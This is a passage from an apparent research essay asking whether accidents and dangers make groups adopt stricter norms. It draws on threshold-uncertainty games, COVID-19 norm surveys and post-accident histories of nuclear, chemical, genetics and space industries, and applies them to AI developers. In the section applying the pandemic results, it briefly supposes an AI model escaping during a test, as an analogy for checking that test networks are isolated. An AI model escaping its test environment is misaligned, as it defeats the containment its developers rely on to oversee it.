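Groups failed to avoid the loss when players were unsure of the threshold for triggering it, but not when they were unsure only of its size. When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, including all ten groups in which the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of 20 groups avoided the loss.

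The reason is that a known threshold makes each player's share decisive. If the other nine have bought 135 chips, the tenth can spend €6 on the last 15 and save €15. With an uncertain threshold, one more chip only makes the loss a little less likely. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range W chips wide, an extra chip within that range cuts the chance of losing €15 by 1/W. Buying it for €1 pays off only if

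15/W + 0.05 ≥ 1,

so when W is less than about 15.8. When the range is 100 chips wide, an extra chip is worth only €0.20 to its buyer, although it is worth €2 to the group as a whole.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), the researchers tested this prediction with narrower ranges:

| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
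|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The intermediate ranges are new, and cooperation collapsed about where the formula predicts.

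These experiments measured cooperation more directly than norms, but the pledges also provide evidence about trust. With a known threshold, players mostly used pledges to say what they would do. With the widest range of possible thresholds, they pledged nearly 16 chips each on average but bought fewer than 8. They also proposed higher group targets than players who knew the threshold, and many said their proposals were meant to encourage others to buy more. If AI companies behave the same way, their public commitments could become more ambitious after a scare while their conduct gets worse, and other companies would learn to ignore the commitments.

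This kind of uncertainty is another reason danger may strengthen a norm of isolating dangerous tests more easily than a norm against racing. Engineers can find out whether a test network is connected to the internet, but they can't find out how much the industry would have to slow down to be safe. A company that slows down can't tell whether its sacrifice has made any difference, and its rivals can always argue that the danger is still far away.

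The comparison with AI is imperfect, because players in these games could make up for a stingy member by paying more, while a reckless AI company might cause a disaster however careful the others are. Players also knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely, whereas nobody has reliable odds for AI. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, uncertainty harmed cooperation most when players didn't know the odds. But *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* found that people sharing a natural resource cooperated about as well when they knew only that a threshold existed as when they knew its range.

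### Warnings that arrive partway through

An AI accident might help by acting as a warning that makes the threshold less uncertain. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested such warnings in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people in groups of six. Each group had ten rounds to collect enough money to reach a threshold. Some groups knew that it was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

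| What the group knew | Groups that collected at least $120 |
|---|---|
| The threshold was $120 | 90% |
| It was between $0 and $240 | 30% |
| The same, then a warning that it was between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| The same, then a warning that it was between $108 and $132 | 70% |

The vague warning had little effect. The precise warning raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance.

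A warning may also reveal that the danger is greater than people thought. In a larger experiment with 750 people, Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, first told groups of five that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they told some groups that it was close to 150. Contributions rose sharply, but only 28% of groups reached 150 tokens after a moderately precise warning and 36% after a very precise one. Neither rate was significantly different from the 28% among groups that had known from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Even when groups knew from the start that they needed exactly 150 tokens, three quarters of their total, only 64% succeeded.

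Uncertainty was less harmful when groups had to contribute less to be safe. Groups that believed throughout that the threshold was between 50 and 150 contributed about as much as groups that knew it was 100, and 80% of them reached 100. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because the range was narrower than in earlier experiments of the same kind. People can therefore sometimes cooperate without knowing the exact threshold, as long as they don't have to contribute too much to be safe. A late warning can also make them contribute more, but by then they may be too far from the threshold to reach it.

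### Adding a rival

None of these games had a winner, whereas an AI company that takes a precaution can lose its lead as well as money. In the online AI race run by Fernández Domingos and Han, players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, although the same two percentages clearly changed how people behaved in Spain.

Competition may explain the contrast, but the games also differed in other ways. In the race, the danger fell only on a winner who had taken risks, whereas in Spain the whole group shared the loss. The Spanish players also had 28 days to learn what others expected, while the race could end after five rounds. Researchers could test whether rivalry stops danger from strengthening norms by running a month-long race in which one player's risk-taking can ruin everyone, varying the size of the risk, and asking players each day what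 they expect their rivals to do and to approve of.

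## Does tightening spread to other norms? Evidence from the pandemic

None of the laboratory games included a norm unrelated to the danger, so they couldn't show whether tightening spreads. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a better test, because researchers had surveyed people in dozens of countries about many kinds of norms only months before it began. They could then repeat the questions and see which answers had changed.

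### What changed in 43 countries

Andrighetto and colleagues collected answers from 30,431 people in 43 countries. The first survey ran from April to December 2019 and the second from March to July 2020, mostly with new people from the same populations. The researchers, who included Gelfand, registered their predictions before looking at the data. They expected tightness to rise, especially where people felt most threatened, and they expected people to punish violations more often and approve of punishment more. Instead they found the following:

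| Outcome | What people were asked | 2019 | 2020 | Size of change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness | Six statements about their country's norms | 1.90 | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Specific norms | How appropriate five norm violations are (0 to 5) | 1.15 | 1.12 | 0.04 |
| Metanorms | How appropriate various responses to them are (0 to 5) | 2.15 | 2.17 | 0.03 |
| Punishment | How often they punish bad behaviour (1 to 5) | 3.00 | 2.96 | 0.07 |
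| Hand washing | In which of six situations people should wash their hands | 4.07 | 4.50 | 0.32 |

Here *d* is the change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect.

Only the hand-washing norm clearly became stricter. The increase was equivalent to about four in ten people adding one more situation to their list of those that call for hand washing. It appeared in 41 of 42 countries (a translation error ruled out Indonesia) and was largest for the situations people thought mattered most for stopping the virus. The norm strengthened in every country for the two most relevant situations, coming home and shaking someone's hand.

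The five norm violations included stealing shared resources, which does more harm in a pandemic, and listening to music on headphones at a funeral, which is unrelated to pandemics. Judgements of three violations shifted in the opposite direction from judgements of the other two. The paper describes the overall change as a slight weakening, but lower numbers mean more disapproval on the scale in its methods section, which casts doubt on that direction. The direction hardly matters, because the change was tiny and disappeared when the analysis allowed it to differ between countries.

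People became slightly more approving of ostracism and slightly less approving of gossip. They also reported gossiping about wrongdoers a little less often and confronting them a little less often. These reported declines are weak evidence of greater tolerance, because people in lockdown had fewer chances to do either.

Most of these questions were about people's own opinions, not their expectations of others, so even the survey's clearest result covers only part of what makes a social norm. The questions on the tightness scale are about other people, and tightness did not rise.

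### How small a change counts as no change

With so many respondents, a change can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. After their main analysis, Andrighetto and colleagues therefore added *equivalence tests*, which check whether a change is reliably smaller than the smallest change the researchers would consider meaningful. They set that threshold at a *d* of 0.1, or 0.08 points on the tightness scale.

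Tightness seems to fail this test, since the average fell by 0.09 points. But when the researchers adjusted for people's age, gender, student status, city and country, the estimated fall was only 0.028 points, with a margin of error from 0.009 to 0.047. Much of the raw fall therefore seems to reflect differences in who answered. For example, six of the 55 locations took part only in 2019.

Everything except hand washing counted as practically unchanged. That conclusion depends on the limit of 0.1, which the researchers set after seeing their results and with little earlier data to guide them. With a limit of 0.05, tightness would not have qualified. The finding that tightness did not rise does not depend on the limit, because the margin of error excludes any increase. This remains true when the analysis allows the change to differ between countries, although tightness could then have fallen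 by as much as 0.073 points.

### Why most norms did not tighten

In the 43-country survey, tightness fell most in the countries where people were most afraid, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The link is weak, and the researchers did not correct for having run many tests, so it doesn't show that fear loosens norms. But it also doesn't support one possible defence of tightness-looseness theory, which is that people in loose countries were not frightened enough. Gelfand called their response "very surprising" in the University of Maryland's *‘Tight’ cultures had fewer cases, deaths from COVID-19, new Gelfand research shows*. Fear did go with a larger increase in hand-washing norms.

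Andrighetto and colleagues accept that the theory might need revising, but they think other explanations are more likely because so many studies link threat to tightness. One is that culture changes slowly. Countries' tightness scores in 2000–2003 correlated at 0.89 with their scores in 2019, so a few months may be too short for much change. If this is right, tightness should have risen in later years.

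Another explanation is selective tightening, in which each danger tightens only a few norms. An epidemic might strengthen norms of hygiene, and an earthquake might strengthen norms of helping. A society that faced many kinds of danger over the centuries would then collect many strict norms and look tight in general. This would reconcile the pandemic results with the comparisons between nations.

A third possibility is that people respond differently to threats they can't see. A virus is harder to assess than an earthquake or an invading army, so it may cause uncertainty and panic, and people who panic may look after themselves first. In early 2020 people hoarded supplies, and other research found that social trust declined. People who saw others hoarding might well have thought their country's norms had weakened.

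Selective tightening fits the results best. Hand-washing norms changed within months in response to an invisible threat, so either of the other explanations would need to account for hand washing as an exception. Government advice to wash one's hands might explain it. Countries with stricter pandemic policies, on an index that included public information campaigns, did not show larger increases, but with only about 40 countries the analysis could have missed any effect smaller than medium-sized.

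The survey also has more general limits. The respondents lived in cities, and many were students, who had less to fear from the virus than older people did. The pandemic reached every country, so there was no unaffected group to show how norms would have changed without it. Tightness might have been falling anyway, although the researchers found no sign that it was already changing differently in the countries where the pandemic was later worse.

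### Wanting stricter norms without having them

Other studies link worry about COVID-19 to a wish for tighter norms, which seems to contradict these findings. In *The Mediational Role of Desire for Cultural Tightness on Concern With COVID-19*, Mula, Di Santo and colleagues (2021) surveyed 315 Italian students during a lockdown and, later, a more varied group of 239 Italians. The second group rated how far their country should have rigid norms, more rules and harsh treatment of people who don't conform. The correlation between worry and the wish for tightness was 0.27 among the students and 0.23 in the second group.

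*Perceived COVID-19 Threat and Reactions to Noncompliant Health-Protective Behaviors* (Baldner, Di Santo and colleagues, 2022) found a similar correlation of 0.24 between perceived threat and the wish for strict norms in general among 624 residents of Lazio, the region around Rome. The link was stronger among older people, who had more to fear from the virus. Participants also rated how they would react to people who ignored masks, distancing or lockdowns, on a scale from approval through indifference and anger to "violent rage". Perceived threat correlated more strongly with harsher reactions (0.35) than with the general wish for strict norms. This is roughly what we would expect if tightening is selective, though the questions differed too much for a precise comparison.

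People in all three surveys were questioned only once, so the results can't show that worry about disease caused the wish for stricter rules. People who like rules may worry more about disease. Correlations of this size leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

Even if worry makes people want stricter norms, they may not get them. As Baldner and colleagues note, a person can live in a loose place and want a tighter one. This desire is a personal belief about how society should be, and weak norms may even strengthen it. Mula and colleagues gave their students statements that included one about whether their country was "too permissive". Someone who had just seen a crowd ignore the distancing rules would probably agree that it was, and would also rate the country low on tightness. A frightened public could therefore want tighter norms while believing that norms had loosened.

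AI developers might react the same way to an accident. If they told a pollster that the industry needed stricter norms, they might mean that they now expected more of one another, or that they had lost confidence in their colleagues.

Some evidence points to actual tightening in small groups. Baldner and colleagues cite a study by Qin and colleagues, who found that Chinese work teams whose members talked more about the COVID-19 crisis also had tighter norms. A work team resembles an AI laboratory more than a nation does. But the tight norms may have come first and led the teams to talk more about the crisis.

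### How distancing norms loosened and partly recovered

Vriens and colleagues measured expectations directly by surveying 1,977 residents of Rome in ten rounds between June 2021 and February 2022, with new people each time. Participants saw a picture of a supermarket queue and used a slider to set the distance between the people in it, from 40 to 160 centimetres. They set the distance they thought others kept, the distance they thought others considered right, and the distance at which they thought others would object. In each round, the person with the most accurate guesses won €25.

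Weekly COVID-19 deaths in the region fell from 74 in June to 7 in August, then rose to 123 by early February. The official rule remained one metre, and the distance people believed others considered right stayed between 104 and 112 centimetres. But the distance they expected others to keep fell from 103 centimetres in June to 95 in August and 92 in mid-November, and it never returned to a metre. The distance at which they expected others to object fell from 91 centimetres to about 80, recovered to 85 by January, and was back at 80 in February, when deaths were at their highest.

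People in Rome still believed that their neighbours approved of the rule, but expected them to follow it less and to tolerate more violations. Surveying people only about what they thought was right would have missed most of the loosening.

Norms began to recover only some weeks after deaths started to rise. For the same number of deaths, people expected others to stand about 7 centimetres closer in the autumn and winter than in the summer. Vriens and colleagues suggest that people notice a few violations more than many acts of compliance, which would make a norm quicker to weaken than to rebuild. The simulation by Roos and colleagues found the reverse, with norms tightening quickly and loosening slowly. But the season had also changed, and by winter more people had been vaccinated, so the same number of deaths may have worried them less.

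The researchers also asked people whether they would object to someone standing too close. Learning that most of their neighbours would object made people more willing to do so by 5 percentage points, but learning that most neighbours kept their distance made them less willing by 18 points. Many who had been ready to object now thought it unnecessary, and others were afraid of an aggressive reply. These answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that if an AI company tells its engineers that nearly everyone in the industry tests models properly, those engineers may be less likely to speak up when someone doesn't.

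*Law and Compliance during COVID 19* reports that compliance also declined over time in the United Kingdom, although most people said they followed the lockdown rules. One of the main reasons people gave for complying was that they expected their peers to disapprove if they didn't. They were also more likely to follow a rule if they believed it was law rather than guidance.

The Rome surveys show how the distancing norm weakened and recovered, but they began more than a year into the pandemic, too late to show how it formed. They asked only about distancing, so they can't show whether tightening spread to other norms. They also ended in February 2022, while the virus was still killing many people, so they can't show whether the norm persisted at all after the danger passed.

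### Whether tight countries coped better

The best-known research on norms and the pandemic is about whether countries that were already tight suffered less, rather than whether tightening spreads to other norms. In *The relationship between cultural tightness–looseness and COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Gelfand, Jackson and colleagues estimated that by 16 October 2020 loose countries had had 7,132 cases and 183 deaths per million people, compared with 1,428 cases and 21 deaths in tight ones. These estimates account for wealth, age, climate, under-reporting and other differences.

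This would be a good reason to want tight norms in a pandemic, but it doesn't show that the pandemic tightened them, because the tightness scores predate it. Gelfand drew the same distinction in an interview for RNZ's *Could 'tight' or 'loose' cultures explain responses to the pandemic?* (2021). She said computer models had shown that groups tighten when a threat arrives, "But, of course, they didn't" in the pandemic. Gelfand considered New Zealand an exception, a fairly loose country whose people accepted strict rules for a time and reported neighbours who broke them.

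One criticism of the link between tightness and deaths is that countries count deaths differently. Sanmarchi, Golinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Gap Between Excess Mortality and COVID-19 Deaths in 67 Countries*, note that confirmed COVID-19 deaths are considered unreliable because health systems vary in how well they identify them. A better measure is *excess mortality*, the number of deaths from all causes above the number normally expected. According to *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, there were 12.3 million more excess deaths than reported COVID-19 deaths. The two figures were nearly equal in Belgium and Sweden, which counted COVID-19 deaths inclusively, and furthest apart in parts of central Asia and most of sub-Saharan Africa. Gelfand and colleagues adjusted for under-reporting, but the accuracy of their adjustment depends on the quality of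 the underlying data.

Countries are also not independent of one another. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, show that countries with a shared cultural ancestry tend to be similarly tight. If related countries also had similar death rates for some other reason, an analysis that treated each as a separate case would overstate the evidence for a link between tightness and deaths. In their simulations of strongly related countries, ordinary methods produced false positives up to 36% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. They also reanalysed twelve published cross-country correlations and found that half might have been due to chance. They did not reanalyse the COVID-19 result, so we don't know whether it would survive such a test.

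The result also depends on how researchers measure tightness. In an analysis of 40 countries, *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity* (Callaghan, 2026) confirmed that greater tightness on Gelfand's measure predicted fewer cases and deaths before vaccines arrived. An alternative measure, based on how much people within a country differ in their values, predicted neither once the analysis controlled for wealth, age and other factors. *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness* found that norm strictness, as opposed to perceived tightness, was associated with higher mortality.

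Tightness may also help with only some dangers. Drummond, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural tightness does not predict action on the collective threat of climate change*, praised the COVID-19 research but found almost no correlation (0.008) between a country's tightness and its carbon dioxide emissions per person. They suggest that the climate result differs because people feel they can do more about a virus than about the climate, the harm from a virus seems closer, and opinions about climate change have long been divided along political lines. Emissions also depend on industry and energy supplies, so the comparison is rough.

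### Applying the pandemic results to AI

COVID-19 disrupted ordinary life far more than any AI incident so far, yet it didn't make people stricter about headphones at funerals. An AI security breach is therefore unlikely to make the public stricter about matters unrelated to AI. The effect on AI developers is less clear. They are a small group who know one another and closely follow news about their field, so their norms could change faster than a nation's. The survey of 43 countries provides little evidence about groups like this.

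If developers responded to an incident as people responded to the virus, they would become stricter about practices they could easily connect to that incident. If a model escaped during a test, the nearest equivalent of hand washing would be checking that the test network is closed. Slowing down in a race with competitors is more like cutting emissions, so the hand-washing result is a poor guide to whether a scare would lead a company to accept a costly delay.

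AI breaches, like viruses, are invisible to most people. If invisible threats do make people more selfish and less trusting, a breach could lead developers to expect less restraint from their rivals. But that effect is only a suggested explanation for the pandemic results, and people did become stricter about washing their hands even though they couldn't see the virus.

The Rome results suggest that developers' norms could loosen between incidents. After several months without one, developers might still say that everyone approved of checking the network, but expect fewer colleagues to do it and nobody to object when someone skipped it. If their norms then took weeks to recover after new signs of danger, as norms did in Rome, the checks would be at their weakest when the next dangerous model arrived.

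## Do professions become stricter after accidents, and does it last?

The surveys in Rome followed one norm for eight months, while some industries have records covering decades after a disaster. People in these industries also know each other better than the residents of a city do, so they can more easily watch and correct one another. But researchers have seldom asked engineers or scientists what they expected of colleagues before and after an accident. Most of the evidence is therefore about what people did and who pressured them, which is only an indirect sign of how their norms changed.

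### Two scares in genetics

The scare over recombinant DNA began in the early 1970s, when the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a kind of human gut bacteria. Some colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Although nobody had fallen ill, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* in July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, including ones like Berg's. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched its estimated risk, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

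The change was narrow, in that biologists still chose their own experiments but now expected one another to contain the risky ones. At first only colleagues could enforce this. From 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, broke such rules in 1980 by treating two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the university's approval, and lost research grants and a senior post as a result.

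The organisers of the pause recalled that scientists observed it, but they had reason to be proud of it, and nobody was inspecting laboratories at the time. The NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s, as experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. A study that only measured how long strictness lasted would count this as a failure, just as it would if a norm had decayed because people stopped paying attention, although relaxing a rule on good evidence is arguably what a profession ought to do.

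The first gene-edited babies were a different kind of scare, because scientists already had a norm against creating them. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start pregnancies until the risks were better understood and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly signed a statement condemning the work. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

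The scandal showed that the norm was strong but the metanorm against staying silent about violations was weak. Several American scientists had known or suspected what He was planning, and some had urged him not to do it, but none had spoken out publicly. In 2020 an international commission recommended a way for scientists to report such concerns across borders, to make silence less acceptable.

Conduct is harder to judge. By 2025 no other scientist had announced the birth of a child from an edited embryo, but fear of disapproval may not have been the reason, since the technique was still unsafe and few people had the skill to try it. American start-ups had also begun raising money for research that could lead to edited babies. As with Asilomar, the evidence consists of accounts of how a few prominent people behaved, and nobody has measured what the rest of the field expects.

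### Three Mile Island and the nuclear plants

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The harm to health was too small to measure, but about 140,000 people left their homes. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and in December 1979 the power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so. By the end of 1980 every American company running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

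The standard account of what followed is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews. Before the accident, each company took little interest in how others ran their plants. Afterwards, the companies realised that an accident at any plant could shut down all of them, so each had a stake in how the others were run. INPO's founding chairman told Rees that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

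In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described how INPO puts pressure on companies. Every two years a team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each site, after two weeks of preparation. A third of them worked permanently for INPO, and the rest were on loan from other companies. The team graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the heads of the 26 companies in a private room and read out every grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner that evening INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of everybody, and a former executive compared the honour to an Academy Award.

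The pressure was also financial. Plants with better grades paid less for insurance, and a company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. INPO could also turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the mid-1980s, INPO inspectors reported that workers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel of industry peers condemned the owner's plan to reopen it. Several top executives lost their jobs.

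These changes can be tested on data about how often reactors broke down. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 American plants. They looked at unplanned shutdowns, most of which begin when a reactor stops suddenly. A sudden stop strains the equipment and gives the safety systems another chance to fail. Dividing the numbers of shutdowns by the time that the reactors were running gives these rates:

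| | 1976–1979 | 1980–1985 | 1986–1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days of operation before a shutdown | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Unplanned shutdowns per reactor-year of operation | 10.0 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Those due to operator error | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Operator errors fell fastest, by about three quarters, and the industry had also expanded training. It had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, and eight times as many training staff in 1989 as in 1979.

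David and colleagues then adjusted for how long each plant had been running since its last refuelling and for other differences. They found that most of the fall in risk came after 1985, mainly at plants that had done badly before the accident. Most of the others did not improve significantly. Peer pressure on the worst performers would produce this pattern. Plants that had been unlucky before 1979 would also have improved, but each plant had about 30 unplanned shutdowns in the first period, too many for luck to explain the whole pattern.

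The delay matters for the theory that threat tightens norms. In the simulation by Roos and colleagues, norms strengthened soon after the danger rose. Here, companies created an institution within nine months, but the largest change in conduct came at least six years later. The accident's main effect may have been to give the industry a body that could keep up the pressure after the fear had faded.

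INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its own inspections at the same time and kept several plants shut for years. Regulation had also begun to tighten before the 1979 accident, so the accident does not explain all of the change. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) finds that the tightening began in about 1970, as environmental groups challenged new plants. Reactors licensed to operate before a July 1971 court ruling had waited an average of 21 months, while those under review at the time of the ruling waited 46. Reactors with longer reviews later had fewer minor safety incidents.

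Opinions differ on how long the improvement lasted. The oil spill commission thought it had lasted three decades. But the Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that some safety problems the NRC had called a high priority had remained open for nearly 20 years, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how Congress turned against strict enforcement in the 1990s. These criticisms are mainly about the regulator, and plants could have kept improving because a working reactor earns money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved when about half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers, although some officials had feared that the new owners would neglect it.

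### Bhopal and the chemical companies

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The public blamed chemical companies in general. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Canadian companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

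On paper, this was a large change in what companies expected of each other, with six codes containing more than 100 practices for preventing pollution and accidents, protecting workers and dealing with neighbours. But the codes set no minimum for how much a company had to cut its pollution, so a firm could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company graded itself, nobody outside checked, and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

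King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members improved anyway. They used the toxic emissions reports that the government had required since 1987, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what would be normal for its size and line of business.

Members started out dirtier than non-members in the same lines of business and improved more slowly over the next six years. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, membership had no significant effect. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 only non-members improved faster than before.

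Firms chose whether to join, which makes the comparison difficult. Those with the hardest pollution problems might have joined to get help, and would then look like slow improvers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if New Jersey officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join the programme, but its Louisiana plant is under no extra pressure. Using this method on 2,735 plants, they again found no reduction in pollution. In some versions of the analysis, toxic air pollution rose by 7–9% at members' plants relative to others, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

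The same researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced accidents by about 3 a year per 100 plants, or 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was the same. Both methods found a reduction, but its true size is uncertain.

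Together, these studies fit selective tightening better than general tightening. Members seem to have reduced accidents, which is what Bhopal was. Routine pollution, which the codes also covered but which had killed no one at Bhopal, did not fall. Self-interest could also explain this pattern, because an explosion destroys a company's own property, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. The data can't separate these explanations, and nobody surveyed chemical engineers to find out whether they had come to think worse of colleagues who neglected accident prevention or pollution control.

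### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months. It redesigned the joint that had leaked hot gas and set up a safety office at its headquarters. The redesigned joint did not cause a loss in any of the 110 launches that followed. On 1 February 2003, however, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing.

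The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reported that foam had come off the shuttle's fuel tank on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which pictures existed. Because the shuttles returned safely, managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters, and NASA went on flying. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia's wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. Diane Vaughan had described the same normalisation of deviance after the Challenger accident, which involved rubber seals.

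By 2003, nobody at NASA would have tolerated a leaking joint like the one that destroyed Challenger. But the broader norm, that engineers should treat unexpected damage as dangerous until they can show otherwise, either had not changed or had not lasted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger disaster. The safety office relied on the shuttle programme for funding while being responsible for checking it. The programme had also lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, while managers pressed to keep to a launch schedule.

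This evidence is all narrative, and investigators who know how a story ended can easily find early signs of trouble. Vaughan also worked with the board, which may be one reason it saw so many parallels with Challenger. What NASA did next is easier to check. After Columbia, crews inspected the heat shield in orbit on every flight until the shuttle retired in 2011, and NASA lost no more shuttles. Again, the clearest change was the one most directly related to the accident.

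### Accidents that changed little

People mostly study a profession's response to an accident because the profession changed, or because a second disaster showed that it hadn't. The studied cases can therefore give a badly distorted estimate of how often accidents lead to stricter norms. Suppose that 10 of 100 serious accidents make a profession stricter, and that historians write about 9 of those 10 but only 6 of the other 90. Someone who read every history would find that 9 of 15 accidents, or 60%, had led to stricter norms, when the true figure was 10%. The AI Impacts catalogue of warning signs has this selection problem because it lists events that activists used to argue for change.

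One way around this problem is to look at every accident of a certain kind. Between 1996 and 2009, companies drilling for oil and gas in the US Gulf of Mexico reported 79 accidents in which they lost control of a well. Few people outside the industry have heard of any of them. In those years the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the industry's safety standards and also lobbied for the industry, opposed a rule that would have made every company show it had a complete system for managing safety. Britain had adopted a similar approach after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both, and their engineers knew about the stricter practices but followed them only in Europe.

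The American government imposed the rule only after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. Eight months earlier, a well off Australia had blown out when its cement seal failed. Halliburton had supplied the cement for both wells. In a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks before the explosion, 46% of respondents said that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

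A famous accident can make one practice stricter without changing related ones. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon introduced a strict safety system, and Congress required tankers to have double hulls. But the oil spill commission found that neither companies nor regulators had done enough to apply the lessons to drilling in deep water. The industry also promised to fund research on cleaning up spills, but forgot the promise as memories of the accident faded.

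Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, including those that led to no policy change. Much depended on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. Scientists and engineers filled that role for earthquakes, and hearings after an earthquake often turned to how to build more safely. Hearings after hurricanes, which had no such group, were mostly about relief money. The Exxon Valdez spill ended years of deadlock over oil pollution law because environmental groups already had a bill to support and pictures of dying seabirds made the harm hard to dispute. The damage at Three Mile Island was mostly out of sight, and two organised camps could keep disputing what it meant.

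In a 2009 article, Birkland calls many reports of "lessons learned" fantasy documents, which officials write quickly to show that they are doing something and which nobody checks afterwards. Birkland's earlier *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) describes how mistaking the cause of an accident can lead to the wrong reform. When TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and a presidential commission recommended tighter airport security. Investigators eventually blamed the fuel tank. Many of the security measures were still incomplete on 11 September 2001.

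Birkland studied what lawmakers pay attention to, rather than what engineers expect of one another. But an organised group may matter in professions too. INPO succeeded partly because the power companies had people who already knew how a well-run plant should work.

### When crises led to international agreements

Treaties are even further from norms, but they show whether alarm in one country can lead its rivals to accept binding rules. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Within five months, countries had agreed on two treaties, one requiring them to warn each other of nuclear accidents and the other on helping each other after one. The 2011 Fukushima accident, which had the same top severity rating, led only to a voluntary plan, and Three Mile Island led to no treaty.

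Responses in other fields have been just as uneven. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and countries agreed to limit them in 1987, two years after researchers reported a hole over Antarctica. The 2003 SARS outbreak led to a revision of existing health rules, but the 2014 Ebola outbreak led to no new binding agreement. COVID-19 led to a pandemic treaty in 2025, but the treaty took more than three years to negotiate, has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

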